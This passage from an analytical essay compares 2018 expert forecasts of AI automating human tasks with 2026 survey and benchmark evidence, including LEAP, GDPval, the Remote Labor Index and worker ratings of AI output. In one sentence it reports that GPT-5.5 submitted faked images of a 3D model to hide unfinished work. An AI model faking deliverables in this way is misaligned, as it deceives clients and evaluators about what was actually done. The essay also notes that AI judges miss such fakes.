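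The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the predicted share of panellists who will choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rapid progress. They expect 90 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 5 percent if it doesn't. With the same beliefs, they could predict a share of 90 percent, which is the most likely result, or 64.5 percent, which is the average of the two possible shares weighted by their chances.

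titotal also thinks that many respondents misread the question, which was long and complicated, and recommends asking for a probability directly. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025 but maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings.

The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because panellists gave the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote. It still depends on how people will judge AI in the future, and they already disagree about today's AI. In 2025, some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while one critic thought the same scenario described something close to AGI.

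### How much of their own work people expect AI to do

Respondents to the 2018 survey had to judge thousands of occupations at once. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The AI expectations gap* by asking people about their own jobs. The AI company Anthropic ran this later survey in August 2026, and over half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

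According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, Anthropic staff expected on average that AI would be able to do the work that fills 75 percent of their working hours by 2030, while employed American adults expected 28 percent. The full samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, though half of the adults answered about 2027 instead of 2030.

People know their own jobs well, and counting hours avoids having to decide how finely to divide tasks. If the workers in a survey are representative and work similar hours, the average of their answers is also an estimate for all working hours in the economy. The American average of 28 percent for 2030 is less than half of the 60 percent that the median 2018 respondent expected by 2028, but the first figure measures hours and the second measures tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

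The drawback is that the bar depends on each person's job. Many people at an AI company write software, while American workers include nurses, cooks and drivers. The two groups could agree completely about AI and still give very different answers about their own work.

Jobs can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also disagreed when they judged the same achievement. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but among those who used it at work, 59 percent of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults. Staff may understand the technology better, or they may be generalising from work that suits it unusually well.

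The samples also differ in smaller ways. The public survey used an opt-in online panel and let respondents answer "don't know". Between 12 and 21 percent did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know".

### Whether "90 percent" narrowed the range

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders led to a dispute about how much the bar matters. The respondents were from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public, and the middle half of this group gave dates from about 2032 to 2037 for a 50 percent chance of AGI. In the 2023 AI Impacts data, the corresponding range for full automation was from about 2045 to some time after 2120.

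In an online discussion, one reader said that replacing "all" tasks with a more practical "90 percent" seemed to have made the range of forecasts ten times narrower. Another replied that the surveys had mainly reached different people. The AI Impacts respondents were researchers who had published at leading AI venues, while the summit's attendees had made AI risk a priority. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety. Researchers who worry more about harms from current AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend such a summit.

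Evidence from other surveys favours the second reader. LEAP experts also had a 90 percent bar and were surveyed within about three months of the safety leaders, but their conditional median was 2050. Forecasts can also be early with a bar of 100 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task is 2030. Those forecasters had chosen to take part in a survey by a group known for its short timelines. Their bar leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it allows no exceptions among cognitive tasks.

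The AI Impacts range is also a poor baseline for this comparison because some of its width comes from combining two different questions. One asked about all tasks and the other about all occupations, and their aggregate dates were 69 years apart. The 90 percent bar may still have narrowed the range somewhat, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

People can give similar dates even when each of them is very unsure. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195. If 59 people all had timelines like that, their 50 percent dates could be almost identical, even though each person's range from 10 to 90 percent spanned more than a century.

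### Which differences come from the bar

A difference in dates can be attributed to the bar only if other explanations are unlikely, which usually means that the same people answered both questions or that researchers assigned the questions at random. In the 2018 survey, the same people answered both questions. They expected AI systems to be able to do 99 percent of human tasks 25 years after 90 percent, and their aggregate forecast put one broadly capable system six to eight years after all systems together. The order of the questions may have influenced the size of these gaps.

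The random assignment in the AI Impacts surveys shows that the 69-year gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from the questions, not from differences between the people who answered them. The gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to automate every occupation than every task, because the two bars are logically almost the same. The 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys can't come from the bar, because the definition stayed the same.

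None of these surveys isolates the effect of a cost limit, a 90th-percentile standard or the exclusion of physical work. LEAP changed all three at once. Its conditional date of 2050 is only seven years after the 2018 survey's date for 90 percent of tasks, but the definitions may still differ greatly in how demanding they are. A single system that has to beat skilled professionals in every office occupation should come later than many systems that match typical humans. Leaving out physical work should make the date earlier, and so should the eight years of progress between the surveys. These effects may partly cancel out, so each could be much larger than seven years.

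LEAP could measure changes in opinion separately from the effect of including physical tasks, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. For example, 264 experts and skilled forecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first and the eighth wave. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale in nine months, and a change in the sample can't explain the rise. If the institute asked one random half of the panel about non-physical tasks and the other half about all tasks, the difference between the two groups' forecast dates would show how many years physical work adds to the forecasts.

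## How the 2018 forecasts compare with AI in 2026

Only one of the survey's dates for a share of human tasks has passed. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 40 percent of human tasks by the summer of 2023 and 60 percent by the summer of 2028. A straight line between the two gives about 54 percent for December 2026. The median date for a 50 percent chance that AI can do half of human tasks is also 2028. The corresponding forecasts for 90 and 99 percent of tasks, 2043 and 2068, are too far off to score.

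The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A 50 percent forecast is hard to evaluate because it scores 0.25 either way. The rest of the probability curve is more informative. If AI can already do half of human tasks, the respondents expected this somewhat too late, but the gamma curve that matches their 2018 aggregate forecast gives about a 34 percent chance of it happening by December 2026.

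One other forecast from the survey has clearly proved too fast. The respondents gave a chance of more than 75 percent that the computing used for landmark AI systems would keep doubling every 3.5 months until 2028. At that rate, it would have grown about 470 million times by December 2026. If a landmark training run cost $1 million in 2018, one now would cost almost $5 trillion, even if computing had become 100 times cheaper, and no company has spent close to that much.

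The deadlines for the calibration questions about self-driving cars and other near-term milestones have passed too. But the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues includes only the number of people who claimed to be certain, not their probabilities, so outsiders can't score those answers.

### Why nobody knows the current share

Scoring the 40 percent forecast requires knowing what share of human tasks AI could do in 2023, which nobody measured. The survey didn't specify which tasks to list, how to weight them or how often AI has to succeed. Even if those questions were settled, a researcher would have to test AI on thousands of tasks.

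Figures on how much people use AI are easier to find than figures on what share of tasks it can do. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that workers used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. The 2018 forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, so a low rate of use doesn't count against them. The closest evidence on AI's abilities comes from three projects that give AI realistic work and have people judge the results.

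### Workers' ratings of AI on thousands of tasks

The broadest of the three is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in the O*NET database and had GPT-4 pick out those where a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least 10 percent, which left 11,768 tasks (62.6 percent). GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and the researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

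The judges were people with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated five answers to the same example on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 means that it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means that it is better. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

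| Standard | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| At least minimally acceptable (7 or more) | 60% |
| At least average-worker quality (8 or more) | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% |

The middle row is closest to the 2018 question, which required AI to perform at the level of a typical human. All three rows understate what AI can do now because they pool the newest models with ones from 2023. The best models of spring 2024 produced acceptable work on about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent.

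The study leaves out purely physical tasks and any that require opening files, using software or a long exchange with other people. Most of the remaining tasks are only partly text, and the models attempted only the text. The judges therefore rated only the written part of a repairer's work, which explains why success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair (69 percent) and lowest in law (49.8 percent). The models also received all the information they needed, and gathering it can be the hard part of a task in a real workplace. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured capability, not adoption.

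Their title describes two ways AI could spread through the economy. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually on almost everything at once. They found a rising tide, because making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. From METR's software tasks, they estimate a slope four times as steep, which would mean a drop of about 26 points.

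In a rising tide, success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so the share of tasks AI can do depends heavily on the required success rate. For the best models of spring 2024, the fitted success rate was 67 percent on tasks of about six minutes and 44 percent on tasks of about five days, and nearly all the tasks in the study lie between those lengths. If every task had exactly the success rate fitted for its length, AI could do practically all of them at a required rate of 40 percent and practically none at 70 percent. The actual difference would be smaller because success rates vary among tasks of the same length, but the study has at most ten ratings per task, which is too few to estimate how much smaller.

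It also means that a gradual rise in success can produce a sudden jump in the share of tasks AI can do. The best models in the study reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of five minutes or less. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect acceptable work on 88 to 97 percent of attempts by 2030, depending on the length of the task. AI would then go from doing very few of these tasks at an 80 percent success rate to doing nearly all of them in about five years. They regard their projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing may slow.

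### AI against professionals in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations, from software engineers to nurses, in the nine industries that contribute most to American economic output. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, experienced professionals compare a piece of work by AI with one by another professional and choose the better one. One task for investment bankers was to prepare an overview of the competitors in last-mile delivery.

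GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of these comparisons in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 percent. There doesn't seem to be a newer figure of this kind. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results from a variant of the test that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points above GPT-5.5, which by the usual Elo formula means winning about 81 percent of direct comparisons. That is a large improvement in three months, but it compares the models with each other rather than with people. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

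GDPval compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals, which is a higher bar than a typical human's. But a win only shows that the AI's work was better than one professional's, not that a client could use it. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half of the time, so the 84.9 percent is not the share of tasks that AI can do.

GDPval also measures feasibility, but only for work that produces something a judge can look at. This excludes nearly everything nurses do at the bedside. Epoch AI adds that the need to run tests quickly and regularly favours "clean" tasks with clear limits. It also points out that AI had matched the experts by early 2026 without much visible effect on the economy. The use of clean tasks is a more serious problem than the missing economic effect, which is weak evidence about feasibility because companies can take years to adopt something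 that already works.

### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on bigger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork and published it in October 2025. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

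The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Part of the gain came from a new setup in which a second AI agent plays a demanding client and sends work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the other 22.

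GPT-5.5 scores 84.9 percent on one test of realistic desk work and 6.3 percent on another, which uses freelance projects. Several differences make the second test harder. Its projects are long, use 72 types of file and lean towards visual work such as 3D modelling, and the AI has to satisfy a client instead of outdoing a rival. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. AI judges often miss such problems. When the test's developers tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold.

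The index leaves out physical work, work done in person and the many small tasks that make up an ordinary job. It measures whether AI can do the work on a fairly generous budget, since the projects were worth about $600 each on average. Its standard, work that a client would pay for, is close to what the 2018 respondents may have had in mind for a freelancer's tasks. But each project combines several tasks, so an AI system that can do nine of the ten steps in an animation still fails the project.

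In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) show the effect of partial credit. They scored AI on regular work at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, against a list of requirements for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Without partial credit, even the newer models that Hong tried a month later fell short of an employee's standard.

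### A rough estimate for all working hours

None of these tests covers the physical work that people are paid to do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. It also gives a figure of 34 percent of working hours, which could cover all physical tasks or only those that robots can do. If it covers only those that robots can do, all physical work would take up about 45 percent of hours.

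The estimate below assumes 40 percent physical work and 60 percent desk work:

share of hours AI can do = 0.6 × (share of desk work) + 0.4 × (share of physical work)

The rows use different measurements for desk work, and the columns use different assumptions about how much physical work to count: none, a quarter, or three quarters if limited settings are included.

| Figure for desk work | No physical work | 25% of physical work | 75% of physical work |
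|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Remote Labor Index, Fable 5) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% (Mertens and colleagues, average-worker quality, all models) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% (Mertens and colleagues, acceptable work, best models of 2025) | 42% | 52% | 72% |
| 85% (GDPval, GPT-5.5) | 51% | 61% | 81% |

The total ranges from 10 to 81 percent, which includes the 2018 figure of 54 percent for today. The choice of test affects the total most, followed by the setting in which a robot has to work. The share of hours counted as physical matters much less. Raising it from 34 to 45 percent changes the 40 percent in the second row by only about three points.

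Some assumptions make every figure in the table too high. The table treats all work that isn't physical as desk work, although much of it involves dealing with people face to face. If that takes up 15 percent of all hours and AI can do none of it, the 40 percent figure falls to 32 percent. The table also counts a 50 percent success rate as half of the work done, when it may mean that AI does all of the work unreliably. Anthropic's own estimate is higher, at about 80 percent of working time "exposed" to robots or language models, but it includes robots that work only in limited settings.

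The worker ratings also show a trend over time, from 60 percent in spring 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The figures for desk work in the next table extend this trend backwards and forwards on the same kind of S-shaped curve that Mertens and colleagues use.

| Date | Desk work | Total with no physical work | Total with 25% of physical work | 2018 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 51% | 31% | 41% | 40% |
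| December 2026 | 79% | 47% | 57% | 54% (interpolated) |
| Summer 2028 | 87% | 52% | 62% | 60% |

The close match between the last two columns is mostly luck, since 25 percent is just a round number. It also depends on lenient conditions: the work only has to be acceptable, AI gets partial credit for tasks at which it often fails, and robots can do 25 percent of physical work in ordinary settings. Under stricter conditions, the 2018 respondents were too optimistic, and by the standard of the Remote Labor Index they were far too optimistic. They were not much too pessimistic unless we count robots that work only in limited settings.

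The forecast of an even chance that AI will be able to do half of human tasks by 2028 looks reasonable on the same assumptions. The share of tasks AI can do passes 50 percent in early 2025 if it can do a quarter of physical work, and in late 2027 if it can do no physical work.

### How forecasters have done since 2025

More recent AI forecasts are much easier to score. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. The table shows some of their median forecasts.

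| Measure | Value at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
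| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on test scores, apart from Cybench, and worse on events outside the tests. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. The group was unusual because half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so the 2025 results didn't show whose long-range dates to trust.

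Todd's review, from October 2026, covers about 18 months and a wider range of people. Todd found that the general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030. The score had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

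The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people. The AI Digest's readers already expected fast progress, so they had less room to underestimate it. Todd's review also includes most of 2026, when progress was even faster. The largest miss in Todd's review was by AI researchers. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

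The general direction is clear, but the misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters may have done the same. Scores in mathematics and programming, and to some extent revenue, all depend on that trend, so one wrong guess about it would make all of those forecasts too low. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

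### Whether that record applies to task shares

The mathematics forecast is the best reason to think that the 2018 dates for 90 and 99 percent of tasks are too late. The same kind of people made that forecast, also about a distant achievement, and it appears to have been almost three decades too late. Many would have expected mathematical research to be among the last tasks that AI would master. If researchers misjudge other hard intellectual work in the same way, AI could be able to do the last few percent of desk tasks long before 2068.

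But a breakthrough in mathematics hardly changes the share of tasks AI can do. If 20 of the 18,786 tasks in O*NET involved mathematical research, mastering all of them would add about 0.1 percentage points. Test scores are also a poor guide to ordinary work. Hong and colleagues note that developers often design tests to track the latest progress in AI, limit them to tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes train their models to do well on them. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate progress on tests and still be roughly right about the share of tasks. The part of the 2018 survey that can be checked fits that pattern, since the medians for 2023 and 2028 look either reasonable or too fast.

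Forecasts of the share of tasks AI can do also depend on robots, which Todd's examples don't cover. According to Anthropic, over the past 50 years robots have become able to do, on average, about 2 percent of the physical work they still couldn't do each year. At that pace, the physical work they can't do halves every 34 years, which is slightly faster than Jones and Tonetti estimate machines have taken over tasks since 1950.

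Suppose AI can soon do all desk work, and physical work takes up 40 percent of hours. To reach 90 percent of all hours, robots would have to do three quarters of the physical work. If they can do a quarter of it today, reaching three quarters would take about 54 years at the historical pace, until around 2081. If tasks that robots can do only in limited settings count, robots can already do three quarters, and AI will reach 90 percent as soon as it can do all the desk work. The 2018 median of 2043 falls between these dates. Robotics may well speed up as the software improves, but the past two years of surprises in mathematics and programming don't show by how much.
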